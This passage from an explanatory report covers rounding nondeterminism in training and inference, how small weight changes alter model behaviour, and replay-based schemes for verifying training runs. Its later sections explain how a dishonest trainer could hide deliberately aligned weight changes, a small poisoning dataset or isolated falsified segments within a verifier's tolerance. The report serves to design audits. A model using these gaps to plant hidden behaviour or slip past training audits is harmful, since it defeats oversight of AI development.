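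Switching to Adam did not change the variation between finished networks in these tests. This need not contradict Kwok and colleagues, because if changing one bit already causes about as much variation as a new random start, a more sensitive optimizer can add little more.

Other researchers found similar effects without changing any weight by hand. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that the weights from repeated runs on a GPU diverged within 100 steps, even with everything else held constant. On ordinary processors, the weights were still identical after 10,000 steps. The paper calls the GPU noise unavoidable, but Summers and Dinneen switched it off for their controlled runs that same year.

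In *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (2022), Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues measured noise from software and hardware on a larger task. They trained a 50-layer network on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, several times with the same seeds but without deterministic tools. The average accuracy was 76.60%, with a standard deviation of only 0.05 points, yet pairs of networks disagreed on an average of 14.68% of the test images. With different seeds and deterministic tools, the disagreement was nearly the same, at 14.89%.

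Zhuang and colleagues isolated the effect of rounding in an experiment on Google's TPUs, chips they describe as deterministic by design. They trained ten small networks with all 50,000 training images in every batch and changed only the order of the images within the batch. The order would not have mattered with exact arithmetic, but the networks' predictions diverged.

### When in training does a difference matter most?

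Kwok and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 up to a chosen step and made two copies. They perturbed the weights of one copy and trained both on identical batches with deterministic software. They confirmed that two unperturbed copies finished with exactly the same weights.

To compare the finished networks, they mixed the two sets of weights in different proportions, such as half and half, and measured the loss of each mixture. If a mixture has a higher loss than expected from the losses of the two networks, there is a barrier between them, and training has taken them to separate low-loss regions.

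A small change to a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier. The same perturbations produced much lower barriers when applied after only 0.5% of training, about 125 steps. Halfway through training, only very large perturbations, around 10% of the scale of the starting weights, produced barriers. A longer warm-up, the period in which the learning rate rises to its full value, made the networks more stable, as did making them wider and shallower. Even combined, these changes did not eliminate the barriers caused by perturbations at the start.

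*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports the same pattern in predictions. In short training runs, slightly changing one weight at the start led to disagreement on 7.0 to 7.5% of test images, and later changes led to less disagreement.

Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes before allowing randomness, and the final accuracies varied nearly as much as when the randomness was there from the start. Their results seem to differ from those of Kwok and colleagues because Summers and Dinneen kept the randomness on after that point, whereas Kwok and colleagues perturbed the weights only once. Ordinary rounding noise also occurs at every step, so a stable late phase doesn't make it negligible.

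Two networks can also have very different weights with no barrier between them. In the fine-tuning experiment where the weights finished about 39 apart, the barrier was zero to two decimal places. Those networks are compatible for averaging, but a verifier comparing their weights would still see a large mismatch.

Networks that have already been trained for a long time are generally much less sensitive to rounding differences than ones with random starting weights. But when Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned saved versions of two language models, the older BERT and the roughly billion-weight OLMo, they found that longer earlier training sometimes made the models less stable. A verifier therefore can't safely assume that rounding noise always fades as training goes on.

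### Language models in 2026

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) retrained a one-billion-weight model twice from bit-identical starting weights, with the data in the same order. After further training, the reruns' responses were barely more similar to each other than those of models with different seeds. The test covers one model and one kind of behaviour, but it suggests that the older findings are not limited to small image networks.

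Rounding differences can also grow in reinforcement learning by changing the text the model trains on. The model generates answers, a program scores them, and the optimizer makes high-scoring answers more likely. To select each word, the software draws a random number and compares it with the model's probabilities. Suppose the first word on the list has a probability of 0.5000001 in one run and 0.4999999 in another. If the draw is exactly 0.5, the runs select different words. The rest of the answer may then differ too, and the next update uses different training data.

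In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of rounding in this setting. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight model to combine four numbers into an expression that equals a target, with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was correct. They kept the seed, data schedule and total batch size the same, and changed only how many pieces the GPU split each batch into before adding up the gradients. In exact arithmetic, all of these splits would give the same gradient.

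Across six ways of splitting the batch, the finished models solved between 32.7% and 46.3% of the problems. The share of failed attempts that they reported as failures varied far more, from 18.6% to 84.8%. The researchers also repeated one configuration five times and got bit-for-bit identical results, so random hardware noise can't explain the spread.

For comparison, models from 20 ordinary training runs with different seeds admitted between 25.7% and 90.3% of their failures. Rounding the same calculation in six different ways had produced a similarly wide range.

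Feng and colleagues argue that behaviour varies most when training does little to determine it. They tested this with the phrase "Thanks for the question." When the training examples included the phrase but nothing indicated when to use it, its frequency in the finished models ranged from 0 to 90%. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use it, 19 of 20 runs ended up following the rule perfectly. This may explain why the success rate varied less than the admissions did, since the reward depended only on success. The phrase experiment varied the seeds rather than just the rounding, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

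### Why do similar scores say so little?

Most of these experiments produced networks with different weights and many different individual answers, but almost the same average accuracy. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* argues that the small differences in test accuracy depend largely on which images happen to be in the test set. Standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet runs perform almost equally well across all the images that the test set could have included.

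But an average doesn't show which inputs a network gets wrong. Two networks that each classify 90% of images correctly could make the same mistakes, or they could misclassify entirely different images and disagree on 20% of the test set. Averages for smaller groups can also be less stable. Zhuang and colleagues trained networks with all sources of randomness active and found that the share of positive examples a network missed varied 4.6 times as much between runs for photographs of men as for the whole dataset. The training data had few positive examples of men.

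A similar loss is no better evidence, because unrelated runs can also end at about the same loss. In the one-weight example above, both runs reached zero loss, but on opposite sides of the ridge.

**Average performance therefore says little about whether two sets of weights share a history.** A large distance between the weights is also weak evidence that they don't, because one bit at the start can separate two honest runs. A very small distance is much better evidence that they do, since independent runs are extremely unlikely to arrive at nearly the same billions of numbers. (One developer may simply have copied the other's weights, of course.)

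### Why do verifiers replay short segments?

If rounding is not reproducible, a verifier who reruns everything from the seed may end up with weights far from the recorded ones, even if the trainer was honest. The verifier may not be able to infer much about the cause from the size of the mismatch. In the fine-tuning experiment by Kwok and colleagues, perturbations that differed a thousandfold in size led to almost the same final distance. Over a long enough replay, a rounding error and an undisclosed change to the data could also produce gaps of similar size.

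Checking only a short segment of training avoids much of this problem. The verifier loads a recorded checkpoint, so the gap starts at zero and has few steps in which to grow. If the gap grows by 0.1% and gains a new error of 10⁻⁹ at each step, as in the illustration above, it is only about 10⁻⁷ after 100 steps. The verifier should still be able to detect an undisclosed change that moves the weights much further than this.

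How short a segment needs to be depends on the run. The first few hundred steps may need shorter segments than the rest, because networks with random starting weights are so sensitive to rounding differences. In reinforcement learning, even a single step can be too long if the verifier's machine generates new answers and a rounding difference makes it select a different word. The training record would then need to include the answers that the trainer's model generated, so the verifier can compute the update from the same text.

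## Can a tiny change in the weights change what a model does?

A tiny change in the weights can change what a model does, although most tiny changes do very little. A small difference early in training can grow because every later step builds on it. A difference introduced after training cannot grow this way, so its effect depends on which weights changed, in which direction, and what "tiny" means.

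### What counts as a small change?

Two files of weights might differ in only a few bits, in only a few weights, or by only a small total distance. A change that is small by one of these measures can be very large by another.

Flipping one bit of a weight can change its value slightly or enormously, depending on the bit. If a bf16 weight is 0.0100098, flipping the last bit of its significand gives the next value up, 0.0100708. Flipping the first bit of its exponent multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸, giving about 3.4 × 10³⁶.

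The usual measure of total distance is the 2-norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the weights. Suppose a network has a billion weights near 0.01, and each moves by one bf16 ULP, about 0.00006. The total distance is about 1.9. Changing a single weight from 0.01 to 1.94 gives the same distance. A verifier who sees only the total can't tell whether a billion weights moved slightly or one weight moved a lot, so it helps to check the largest single change as well.

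### When does a model choose a different word?

To continue a text, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest score, so it adds no deliberate randomness. The gap between the top two scores is the decision margin.

Suppose the top two scores are 12.0 and 11.9, a margin of 0.1. Raising both by 5 leaves the margin and the choice unchanged. If the first falls by 0.04 and the second rises by 0.05, the first is still higher by 0.01. If the second rises by 0.07 instead, it becomes the higher score and the choice changes. In general, the choice changes only if some competitor gains more on the leader than the gap between them. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) derives this condition and tests it by running models at different numerical precisions. The margin differed roughly 150-fold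 between the cases where the choice changed and those where it didn't, while the size of the error inside the network did not separate the two groups.

Each token the model generates becomes part of its input for the next one. After one token changes, the model is continuing a different text, so the rest can differ even without further rounding errors.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, researchers gave a Qwen model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, using greedy decoding and generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Those eight account for at most eight of the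 80 texts, so the other 992 must have split later into at least 72 versions.

The cause was the batch size, which varied with the load on the server and changed the order of additions. When the researchers switched to kernels that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how such differences affect test scores. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion weights on mathematics and programming problems in 12 settings, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. With greedy decoding in bf16, one reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the settings.

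*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* cites this result as a difference of up to nine points, but that figure is the standard deviation, so it understates the difference. For 12 scores on 30 problems to have a standard deviation that large, the best and worst settings must differ by at least six problems, or 20 points. But 30 problems is a very small test, and on the larger MATH500 set the same model's standard deviation was about one point.

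The length of the answers varied too. On AIME'24, the reasoning model's answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens across the settings, compared with about 210 for an ordinary model of similar size. Reasoning models write much longer answers, which gives them more opportunities to diverge. (The researchers also allowed them up to 32,768 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the ordinary models.)

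In one pair of diverging answers from the paper, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one setting. Under another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The gap in the first setting corresponds to a difference of 0.125 in the scores, which is the spacing between adjacent bf16 values (one ULP) for scores between 16 and 32.

In bf16, more than 90% of the reasoning model's MATH500 answers diverged between settings, while in fp32 only 2.2% did. Yuan and colleagues also tried storing the weights in bf16 and converting them to fp32 for each calculation, which kept divergence below 3.4%. Most of the variation therefore came from doing the arithmetic in low precision, not from storing the weights that way.

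### How common are near-ties?

A rounding difference usually changes a token only when the top candidates are nearly tied. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) measured margins in a study of speculative decoding, in which a model checks several guessed tokens at once instead of generating them one by one. The median margin over 18,689 positions was 3.12, far too large for rounding to overcome. But 8.1% of the positions had a margin of 0.25 or less, or about 81 positions in a 1,000-token answer. All but one of the 296 divergences occurred at margins of 0.25 or less, and the exception was at 0.375. A position's distance into the text predicted divergence no better than chance.

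Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for how often small disturbances change a token:

share of tokens changed ≈ ½ × ρ × average shift in the margin

Here ρ is the density of margins near zero, meaning the share of positions per unit of margin. The factor of one half accounts for shifts away from the runner-up, which can't change the choice. If 8.1% of positions lie within 0.25 of a tie, ρ is about 0.32. An average shift of 0.03 would then change about five tokens in 1,000. This estimate is rough and leaves out exact ties, which even the smallest disturbance can break. In Felicio's bf16 tests, the median share of positions with an exact tie was 1.16%.

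Training can make near-ties less common. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, fine-tuned a model with a penalty for small margins, then changed the batch size and compared its answers to school mathematics problems. The penalty reduced the share of divergent answers from 53.8% to 38.1%, but it also lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. The remaining near-ties were just as fragile, since the tokens that still changed had the same median margin as before, 0.125.

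### Random and aligned changes

Thinking Machines and Yuan et al. kept the weights fixed and varied only the arithmetic, so their experiments don't measure the effect of changing the weights. They are still relevant because a small disturbance can change which of two nearly tied options scores higher, whether the disturbance comes from a different order of additions or from different weights. But weight changes of the same size can differ greatly in how much they disturb the scores.

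To see why, let s be one output of the network, such as the margin between two particular tokens after a particular prompt. Let aᵢ be the rate at which s changes as weight i grows. These rates form the gradient of s. If each weight i moves by a small amount dᵢ, then

Δs ≈ a₁·d₁ + a₂·d₂ + … + aₙ·dₙ

Suppose no weight may move by more than e. If every weight moves by exactly e, up or down at random, most of the terms cancel. The typical size of the total is

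e·√(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)

which is e times the 2-norm of the gradient. Now suppose each weight moves by e in whichever direction lowers s. Nothing cancels, and s falls by

e·(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ|)

which is e times the 1-norm of the gradient.

The 1-norm is at most √n times the 2-norm, with equality when all n entries have the same size. With four weights and entries of 1 or −1, random signs typically change s by 2e and aligned signs change it by 4e. Only one of the 16 combinations of signs lowers s by the full 4e. With a billion weights, the ratio between the norms can reach about 31,600.

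Suppose a model has a billion weights near 0.01, every gradient entry has a size of 0.001, and each weight moves by one bf16 ULP. If the signs of the moves are random, the margin typically changes by about 0.002, but according to the same formula it changes by about 61 if every move pushes it in the same direction. Moving 6% of the weights in the aligned direction would be enough to close the median margin of 3.12 in *Vega-Fafnir*.

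The random change and the fully aligned change both move every weight by one ULP, so they are equally far from the original weights whether the verifier measures the total distance or the largest single change.

If the signs are independent, the chance that a random change has more than ten times its typical effect is less than one in 10²¹. But if 51% of the signs point in the direction that lowers s, instead of half of them, the average effect in this example is more than 600 times the typical random one. Real rounding errors may not be independent. For instance, hardware that always truncates could push many weights the same way. Measurement is needed to determine whether such a bias lines up with a model's gradients.

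The estimate also has several limits:

- The gradient changes as the weights move. A predicted change of 61 is therefore not a forecast, since the straight-line approximation would probably fail well before that.
- The factor of √n is a maximum. If 1% of the weights account for the whole gradient in equal shares, the ratio for a billion weights falls to about 3,160. If a single weight accounts for all of it, the ratio is 1.
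- The calculation covers one output after one prompt. The changes that lower this margin may leave others alone, or even raise them. A broad change in behaviour needs a direction that works across many prompts, and the calculation doesn't show that one exists.

### What happens in real models?

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared random and worst-case weight changes with the same 2-norm. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusing harmful requests.

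When the weights were changed at random, the scores stayed level up to a certain distance from the original weights and collapsed beyond it. Chen and colleagues call the level region a basin and found that larger models have larger basins. For one Qwen model, they concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the refusal score unchanged when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight. For a weight near 0.01, that standard deviation is more than 160 bf16 ULPs.

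To find a worst-case direction, they used an optimizer to make the model perform as badly as possible. All the capabilities they tested collapsed at the smallest distance in their plots. This is strong evidence that direction matters as well as distance, and that some directions are bad for many prompts at once. It doesn't show how small a harmful change can be, because there are no results for shorter distances.

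Within the basin, random changes left scores level, but the models often worded their answers differently while still reaching the right result. On tests that measure the probability of the right answer, rather than just whether the model gives it, however, performance changed smoothly.

### Can a single weight matter?

In some models, a few weights matter far more than the rest. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one weight in Llama-7B to zero, and the model's average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, rose from 5.67 to 1,211 on a standard collection of Wikipedia text. Setting 7,000 other large weights to zero instead, some larger than this one, lowered average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

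The weight is in an early layer, where it multiplies an already large internal value to produce a huge one. Skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged, then pass the huge value through the rest of the network, where it holds down the probabilities of very common words. After the text "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the weight, its top choice was "the", at 9.0%. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the huge value, they recovered only about 42% of the lost quality, so the weight must also act in other ways.

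They found between one and six of these "super weights" in each model they list. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the published positions in five models and confirmed that perplexity rose enormously in all five. They then zeroed weights chosen only by size in five other models and found no measurable effect. Those models may have no super weights, or their super weights may not be among the largest.

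Their results also show that a test can understate the damage. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but its accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A model may still rank the right answer above three wrong ones even when it can no longer write sensible text.

Other researchers have found larger critical parts. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling three of the more than 1.1 billion neurons in a 72-billion-weight model made it collapse completely. Mixture-of-experts models divide some of their layers into many small subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. According to *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, removing three of one Qwen model's 6,144 experts made its output repetitive and uninformative.

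In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) looked for super weights in several mixture-of-experts models. All of the models had candidates, but only the Qwen model stopped writing coherent text when Wesel set these weights to zero. This was a small experiment published on a company blog, so it is weak evidence that mixture-of-experts models are generally more robust.

These experiments show that counting the changed weights is a poor way to judge whether a change is harmless. They don't show that rounding a super weight is dangerous. Setting a weight to zero changes it by 100%, whereas one bf16 ULP is less than 1% of an ordinary weight. Yu and colleagues also multiplied the super weights by factors from 0 to 3 and found that making them somewhat larger improved accuracy slightly.

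### Why does quantization usually do so little harm?

Quantization is evidence in the other direction. It rounds each weight to one of a small number of allowed values (256 with 8 bits), so nearly every weight changes. If a layer's weights range from −1 to 1, evenly spaced values are about 0.008 apart, so rounding can change a weight by up to about 0.004. For a weight of 0.01, that is about 39% of its value, or 64 bf16 ULPs.

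Even so, when Yu and colleagues used simple 8-bit rounding for Llama-7B's weights and internal values, its perplexity on the Wikipedia text rose only from 5.68 to 5.83. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose more, from 7.51 to 8.70. *Cherry on Top* (Cui and Wang, 2024) reduces most of a model's weights to 3 bits and reports performance competitive with the 16-bit version.

Part of the explanation is that many quantization methods protect the most influential weights. Cui and Wang keep a small set of critical weights at high precision. Yu and colleagues examined two other methods on Llama-7B. One multiplied the super weight by 12 before rounding, and the other kept it in a 16-bit format.

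Another reason is that quantization errors behave much like random ones. Felicio compared 802 altered copies of 19 models with the originals, giving each copy the same text as its original so that one changed token couldn't affect the next. The alterations included several kinds of quantization, the removal of weights or whole layers, and added random noise. Standard compression methods disturbed the decision margins about as much as random noise of the same strength, and a few disturbed them slightly less. So although quantization changes nearly every weight, there is little sign that the changes combine to push the model away from its original choices.

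Quantization still changes some individual token choices. Felicio found that the share of changed tokens closely follows the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' token probabilities. If the total variation averages 2%, roughly 2% of the top choices change. With 2-bit weights, 94 to 100% of them changed.

### Why noise doesn't bound chosen changes

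Experiments with rounding, random noise and quantization test weight changes that nobody selected for their effect on a particular behaviour. A verifier could learn a lot about how far honest weights drift apart by repeating an honest run 1,000 times. But even if all 1,000 models behaved alike, the verifier would learn very little about the worst change of the same size, because random samples almost never come close to it.

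A dishonest trainer can choose weight changes deliberately instead of sampling them at random. Such changes can even add hidden behaviour that testing may miss, and Chen and colleagues describe a model that lost its safety behaviour while its other scores stayed intact. The verifier's tolerance and the way it measures distance determine how much room a trainer has for such changes. Evidence that ordinary rounding noise is harmless doesn't show that every difference below the tolerance is harmless.

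For that, the verifier would need a bound on the worst case. Chen and colleagues derive one from the size of the basin, but it applies to a specially smoothed version of a model, not to the ordinary model a trainer would hand over.

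## How is a training run checked when the match is only approximate?

A verifier who can't expect a bit-for-bit match can still replay short segments of the recorded run and accept small mismatches. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) worked out the basic procedure in *Proof-of-Learning*. They intended it for developers who want to prove that they trained a model somebody else claims to own, or to check whether strangers they paid to do part of the training actually did it.

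### Replay with a tolerance

During training, the trainer saves the weights every k steps. For every step, it logs which examples went into the batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. The trainer then encrypts this record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp. This prevents anyone else from copying the record later and claiming to have had it first.

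When a check is due, the verifier does the following:

1. Test whether the starting weights look like a random draw from the claimed distribution. If training started from an existing model, that model needs an accepted record of its own.
2. Measure how far the weights moved between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints.
3. Select the few segments with the largest movement in each pass through the data.
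4. Check the data for each selected segment against the logged hashes, then replay the segment.
5. Accept the segment if the distance between the replayed and recorded weights is within the tolerance.

Jia and colleagues check the largest weight changes because updates in honest training tend to be small, so an invented checkpoint is more likely to produce a large change. The test of the starting weights is fairly strict. In a 20-layer network, at least one layer failed it after about seven training steps, when the network was still barely better than guessing.

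The tolerance has to be larger than the measured mismatch from any honest replay, but smaller than the measured distance between two networks that separate parties trained from different starting weights. Replay errors are reported as a share of this second distance, so an error near 1 means that the two sets of weights look unrelated.

For the 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, replaying single steps gave an error of about 0.001, while repeating all 78,000 steps with the same starting weights and batches gave 0.955. PyTorch's deterministic operations reduced the latter to 0.569, which is still far too large to be useful, and made no such difference for a 50-layer network. But replaying only one pass through the data at a time (390 steps) kept the error well below 1, so a trainer who already saves a checkpoint after every pass would need no extra ones.

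If the data are private, the trainer can reveal only the batches in the selected segments. This protects less of the data when training passes over it many times. If the verifier replays 1% of each pass and the trainer reshuffles the examples every time, then after 200 passes the verifier has seen 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%, of the dataset. For a language model trained on each document once, the verifier sees 1%.

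### Measuring the mismatch

The distance between two unrelated networks is a poor yardstick for a short segment, since the weights may move only a small part of that distance during the whole segment. Choi and colleagues compare the mismatch with the movement in the segment itself. Let W₀ be the recorded weights at the start of a segment, W₁ the recorded weights at the end, and W₁′ the weights at the end of the replay. Then

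reproduction error = ‖W₁′ − W₁‖ / ½(‖W₁′ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the 2-norm. If the original segment and the replay both moved the weights by 10 and ended 0.2 apart, the error is 0.02. If they moved equally far in perpendicular directions, it is about 1.41. The largest possible value is 2.

The verifier accepts a segment if this error is below the tolerance. Suppose 99.9% of honest replays have errors below 0.05, while leaving certain documents out of the record leads to errors between 0.03 and 0.10. With a tolerance of 0.05, the verifier wrongly rejects one honest segment in a thousand and misses the omissions with errors below 0.05. A tolerance of 0.03 would catch all the omissions but would also reject every honest segment with an error between 0.03 and 0.05. No tolerance avoids both mistakes if the two ranges overlap.

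False alarms also add up. If each honest segment has a 0.1% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, then an honest run has a 9.5% chance of at least one failure in 100 replays and a 26% chance in 300. A verifier who wants to check more segments therefore needs a looser tolerance or a second look at failures. Choi and colleagues suggest replaying a failed segment several more times to see whether the recorded weights are a clear outlier among the results. (If the verifier's software is deterministic, these replays have to run on different hardware, because the same machine would just give the same answer again.)

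### How many segments are enough?

Suppose a share s of the segments is false, the verifier replays k segments chosen at random, and a false segment always fails when replayed. Each draw misses the false segments with probability 1 − s, so all k draws miss them with probability (1 − s)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If 1% of the segments are false, 100 checks have a 63% chance of catching at least one, and 300 checks have a 95% chance. In general, a 95% chance takes about 3/s checks, where s is the fraction of segments that are false, regardless of how long the run is.

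The odds are much worse if the trainer altered only one segment. With one false segment among 800, a verifier who replays 100 different segments finds it with probability 100/800, or 12.5%. To reach 95%, the verifier would have to replay 760 of the 800, which is almost the whole run. **Random sampling is good at catching widespread falsehoods and bad at catching isolated ones.**

Shorter segments reduce the compute needed for each replay but require more checkpoints. OPEN-1B, the auditable language model described earlier, had 80,957 training steps, and its weights and optimizer state take up about 16 GB. Saving a checkpoint every 100 steps of a run like this would take about 13 TB of storage, and replaying 300 random segments would repeat 37% of the training. Saving one at every step would reduce the repeated training to 0.4% for the same number of replays, but increase the storage to 1.3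 PB.

Choi and colleagues propose a way around this. The verifier picks a segment, and the trainer reruns it on its own cluster while saving checkpoints at shorter intervals. The verifier then picks a shorter segment between two of those checkpoints, and they repeat the process until the segment is short enough for the verifier to replay. This would also help a verifier who can't obtain the trainer's hardware. But if the arithmetic isn't reproducible, each rerun will end with weights slightly different from those in the recorded checkpoint, so the verifier needs a tolerance there too.

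### A test on small networks

In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested a scheme of this kind, designed for scientists who want to verify each other's results, on 2,700 training runs. The trainer first posts a full description of the planned run. After each pass through the data, the trainer publishes a single hash that fixes all the checkpoints from that pass. Random numbers generated after the hash is published then determine which segments the verifier will replay. The trainer can delete the checkpoints not needed for the replay, which cuts storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

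The verifier trains a reference model from the same description, using 30% of the trainer's data. It then replays segments of this run to measure how much honest replays differ on its own machine, and sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error. Nguyen and colleagues calculate the error by dividing the mismatch by the movement in the replay alone, so a segment in which the recorded weights never moved has an error of exactly 1.

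The reference run also supplies typical gradient statistics, and a second program looks for submitted runs whose statistics seem abnormal.

The experiments used three small networks with between 100,000 and 500,000 weights. In the dishonest runs, the trainer flipped the sign of some gradient entries, corrupted part of the training data, or skipped the last 10, 30 or 50% of training and made up the rest of the record. The verifier replayed ten segments of 50 steps from each run.

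| Task | F1 | Honest runs rejected | Runs accepted with 10% invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying particle-physics events | 0.966 | 0% | 38% |
| Telling cats from dogs | 0.906 | 4.4% | 47% |
| Reconstructing handwritten digits | 0.976 | 0% | 31% |

F1 combines the share of rejections that were correct with the share of dishonest runs that the verifier rejected. A perfect verifier scores 1, and one that rejected every run here would score 0.40.

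The averages are high partly because six of the nine types of dishonest run altered every training step, so replaying any segment would expose them. The verifier rejected all of these runs. Runs with partly invented records were harder to catch. With 10% of a run invented, ten random draws should miss the invented part up to 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the time, which roughly fits the last column. The verifier accepted only 2 to 4% of the runs with 30% invented and none with half invented. Catching 95% of the runs with 10% invented would take 29 replays instead of ten.

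Replay alone performed as well as replay combined with the gradient statistics on two of the three tasks, and slightly better on the third. None of the statistical detectors could distinguish invented records from genuine ones, because the invented records reproduced the statistics of real training.

The cat-and-dog network also shows how unstable a calibrated tolerance can be. Its GPU operations were not reproducible, and the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 depending on the verifier's reference run. At 0.84, a recorded checkpoint passes even if it is wrong by 84% of the distance the weights moved. In one case, the verifier replayed the segment in which the trainer had stopped training. Only the first 35 of its 50 steps were real, but the segment passed because its error was 0.58 and the tolerance was 0.65.

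A full check took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, mostly because of the reference run. Replaying the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. That is tolerable for these networks, since the medium-sized ones took 25 seconds or less to train.

These experiments were very far from frontier scale. The largest network had 501,321 weights. OPEN-1B is about 3,200 times larger, and the 235-billion-weight Qwen model that Thinking Machines tested is about 470,000 times larger. Repeating the full training run of a model like that is not realistic as a routine check. A verifier could calibrate the tolerance on a short run instead, but these experiments don't show whether that tolerance would hold for the rest of training. Networks this small also don't need to exchange gradients between GPUs, which is a source of mismatches in large runs.

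Nguyen and colleagues also note that they simulated the scheme without building the public ledger for the hashes, and that they did not test trainers who design a record specifically to pass replay. Either the ten draws must stay secret until the trainer has committed to the whole run, or each segment needs its own independent chance of selection. The verifier should also confirm that each segment ends exactly where the next one begins, and that the last one ends at the submitted model. This check requires only comparing hashes, without replaying any training.

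### Calibrating on more hardware

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, tried to set a tighter tolerance for larger models. In their setting, a customer pays a provider to fine-tune a model. After replaying a segment of training, the verifier uses the same batch to compute one gradient from the replayed weights and another from the recorded weights, then compares these gradients instead of the weights. The tolerance limits how the differences are distributed, rather than only their total size, so a few large differences are less likely to go unnoticed among millions of small ones.

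To calibrate the limits, they replayed honest training on ten GPU models, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. They set the limits from the first 100 steps and applied them to the next 3,000. The tests covered language models, an image classifier and an image generator, and honest replays failed at most 0.433% of the time in any of them. In use, they make the limits three times wider. When a committee of five verifiers checked 5% of the 2,000-step segments, the scheme added 14.3% overhead to training.

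They also reused the wider limits in settings they had not calibrated for, such as another dataset. The failure rate for honest segments averaged 0.055% but reached 1.1%. In this scheme, the provider loses its payment and part or all of a deposit if any checked segment fails. With 25 checked segments and independent failures, the scheme would penalize about 1.4% of honest providers at the average rate and 24% at the highest. A verifier should therefore recalibrate when the data change.

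Su and colleagues found that tolerances on the distance between weights became looser as segments got longer, but their limits on gradients did not. This is a reason not to use long segments to save storage if the verifier compares only weights. Their models were much larger than those in *SciCheck*, but most of the tests trained only about 25 million weights of a 4-billion-weight model, and none trained a large model from scratch. The scheme also covers only falsehoods that affect the gradients, so it does not cover direct changes to the optimizer state.

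*TAO* (2025) makes the comparison finer by setting tolerances for single operations in a network. It combines a theoretical cap on the rounding error with tighter limits based on measured errors. The cap is looser because it has to allow for the worst case, but it doesn't depend on how many machines were tested. If a result exceeds the cap, the party that computed it has to prove that it is valid. Otherwise, a committee repeats the operation and applies the tighter limits.

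### What does the verifier concede?

When the check allows a tolerance, any set of weights close enough to the replayed result can pass, rather than only the one that matches exactly. The verifier can't tell which of these sets honest training would have produced.

An approximate check can accept a wide range of weights. Suppose a segment of training moves the weights of a billion-weight model a distance of 10, and the tolerance is 0.05 of that distance. The recorded checkpoint then passes if it is within about 0.5 of the replayed one. Every weight could be off by 0.000016, which is about 17,000 fp32 ULPs for a weight near 0.01, or a single weight could be off by 0.5. Whether such a difference is harmless depends largely on its direction (see "Can a tiny change in the weights change what a model does?").

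False claims about the data can also fall within the tolerance. If leaving ten documents out of the record changes the weights at the end of a segment by less than 0.5, the segment passes. Choi and colleagues accept that any check using much less compute than retraining will almost certainly miss records that are wrong about only a few examples. They say their methods can't yet detect copyright violations, small amounts of data added to plant hidden behaviour, or direct changes to the weights whose total size is small.

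Replaying a segment of training can reveal larger omissions. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, an older language model with 124 million weights, and added undisclosed data to one segment. Replay errors were clearly higher than in honest replays when the added data was 50% more text of the same kind, or 5% more text from the code-sharing site GitHub. In a 70-million-weight model from the Pythia family, about 3% more text was enough. A regulator could therefore use this check to look for a large hidden dataset, but not for a handful of documents.

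### Has the checkpoint seen its data?

According to Choi and colleagues, later research showed that early replay schemes could accept false records. They respond by combining tests that take little enough compute to run on every segment with commitments to the random seed and data order (see "What does a successful replay leave unproven?").

These tests rely on the fact that a language model predicts text slightly better just after training on it. For a training example d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define

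memorization = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

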